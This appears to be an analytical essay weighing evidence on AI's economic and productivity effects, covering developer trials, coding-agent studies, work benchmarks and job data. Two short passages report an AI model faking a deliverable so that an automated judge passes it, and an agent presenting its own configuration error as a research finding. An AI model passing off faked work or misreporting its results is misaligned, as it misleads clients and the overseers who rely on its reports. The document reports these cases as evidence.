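In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they needed to do anyway, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The tools they used are now nearly two years old, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to be careful with self-reports.

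METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI than without it. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time. Neither result is clearly different from zero, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low, because the developers who gained most from AI were reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

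A study can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have four tasks that take ten hours each by hand and nine with AI, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 60 hours to 38, a saving of 37%. If the developer kept the fifth task out of the study, the measured saving would be only 10%.

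METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for large gains within the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, rising to 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. The speed-up on the missing tasks could therefore be very large only if those tasks were quite unlike the submitted ones, as the 20-hour job was.

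METR has since turned to surveys. In May 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. The developers in METR's early 2025 study overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19/0.80). If the people surveyed were as far off, their true gain would be between nothing and a third. Value differs from speed, though, because someone may use AI to do better work in the same time.

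### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers can write code faster without their company producing much more software, because colleagues still have to review each change. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Chen and Stratton of Harvard studied 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026, using records of their code, project tickets and calendars. The companies adopted AI at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet.

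After a company adopted coding agents, its programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The company did not finish a statistically significantly larger number of tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. The title of Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), which quotes an Ars Technica report on the study, is slightly too strong because the data are also consistent with a modest gain.

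Review can absorb the gain. Suppose a team writes 90 changes a week and can review 100, and agents raise the number written to 117. If each review now takes 10% longer, the team can review only 91. It finishes one more change a week than before, and the queue grows by 26 changes a week.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a larger effect among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. With autonomous agents on top of earlier AI tools, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Most of the gain disappeared before release, though a 30% increase in releases is still large. Chen and Stratton's figures are probably lower partly because they average over everyone at a company that adopted agents, including people who hardly used them.

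Agents may not have caused every change in how people review code. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers whose open-source projects had adopted agents with 228 whose projects had not. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient in both groups. At the companies Chen and Stratton studied, reviews became slower, so the size of the bottleneck may depend on how strictly an organization requires checking.

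The review bottleneck exists partly because companies can't yet rely on AI to catch its own mistakes, so they still need people to review code. Reviewing code, like writing it, is non-physical work, so AI that met LEAP's definition of AGI would do it better than most professionals. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to relieve such bottlenecks. If it does, a company's output could rise suddenly after years of small gains.

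### Tests made from paid work

Three tests try to measure AI directly on work that people do for money.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | GPT-5.2: 70.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects in 23 fields | Work at least as good as the professional's | GPT-5.2: 2.5%; Claude Fable 5: 15.8% |
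| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Share of quality criteria met | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra: 65% |

The first two tests both compare GPT-5.2's work with a professional's, but its results differ by a factor of 28, mainly because the tests involve different kinds of work. OpenAI built GDPval from tasks that take an expert about seven hours on average, and most end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The model gets the necessary background with the request and can produce most of these files by writing text or code.

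The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and more varied. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they total over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Many involve architecture, animation, audio or 3D design, so an agent has to use specialized software and notice when the result looks or sounds wrong. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic pictures.

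The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026, Fable 5 matched the professional on 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for the best agent at the test's launch in October 2025. The newer agents also had better supporting software, including a separate agent that criticized each draft, so the models may account for only part of the rise. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount each time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average fee, and a client would still have had to identify the acceptable results.

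Automatic grading doesn't yet work for these projects. The Center's AI judge agreed with human graders about older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture that it had made separately with an image generator. A judge that doesn't open the 3D file won't notice that the picture wasn't made from it. Using such a judge to score reinforcement learning would risk teaching models to fake their work, which helps explain why progress has been slower here than in mathematics.

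Time horizons like METR's don't suit these projects, because an agent's success rate does not fall as the projects get longer. Agents take minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Even the best models make mistakes that a competent employee would catch. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it reported this as an important finding about the models. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

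An AI that scores 65% may take over much less than 65% of the work, because someone who has to check everything and repair a third of it may save little time. Once a model is reliable enough, though, the time saving comes all at once. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. It found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks and rarely makes sudden jumps on a few. If many tasks are just below the level that employers accept, steady improvement could bring many of them up to it within a short time, making AI's effects look more abrupt than its progress.

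Researchers also disagree about which jobs to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, arguing that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few. Their own test leaves out government and real estate and covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. That choice makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but a broad sample is better for judging AGI under a definition like LEAP's.

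### Fast technology and slow institutions

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will keep improving quickly and will transform society, but that how soon it does so will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. The paper calls for research into whether computer simulations could safely replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean a tool that spreads through society over time, rather than something like a new species.

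Someone who expects AGI in 2027 could accept all of this, since it concerns what happens after AI becomes capable. The main disagreement is over Kapoor and colleagues' separate claim that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use checkable tasks. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

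AI systems score much higher on difficult math tests than on freelance work, but whether the gap is growing depends on how one measures it. In late 2025, the best scores were about 40% on FrontierMath and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests freelance work. By summer and autumn 2026, they were 94% and 15.8%. The difference grew from about 38 percentage points to 78, while the ratio fell from 16 to 6. FrontierMath scores have almost no room left to rise, so the difference in points will soon have to shrink if freelance scores keep rising.

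Success rates on freelance projects could rise quickly. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose from 0.026 to 0.19, doubling about every three months. At that rate, the best agent would succeed on 90% of projects around the end of 2027. This estimate is fragile because it rests on a few measurements, better software contributed to the rise, and the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones agents can already complete. But a forecaster who cites the low success rate as a reason to expect AGI in 2050 also has to explain why improvement would slow so much.

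### Revenue, working time and jobs

AI's effect on the whole economy is still small, but businesses usually take a long time to reorganize around a new technology. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, and electric motors did not supply half the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920. The small effect so far is therefore weak evidence about whether AGI exists or is close.

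A calculation with invented numbers shows how weak. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI already exists might expect to see no clear economic effect this soon with 70% probability if it does exist and 95% if it doesn't. Seeing no effect should then lower the 20% to

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 16%

Slow adoption can't explain the agents' failures on the Remote Labor Index, however. The agents had the client's instructions, the files, the software and up to 24 hours, and no manager or regulator restricted them. The failures are direct evidence of what the agents could not do in July 2026.

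By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, which shows that customers find AI useful. But revenue is a poor measure of how much work AI does, because competition can push the price of a task far below what a person would charge for it.

Productivity statistics show little effect from AI, perhaps because it has saved little working time so far. At the end of 2025, people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks. If those tasks took up 5.7% of their working time and AI made each a quarter shorter, it saved about 1.4% of all working time. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percent a year, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of productivity.

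The evidence on jobs is mixed. Using data through March 2026, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at companies that adopted coding agents, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff. For engineers alone, they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so their data are still consistent with a sizeable loss of programming jobs. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. That is about 1% of the roughly ten million people American employers normally lay off or dismiss in six months. The true number could be lower if companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher if they don't mention AI or if they stop hiring instead.
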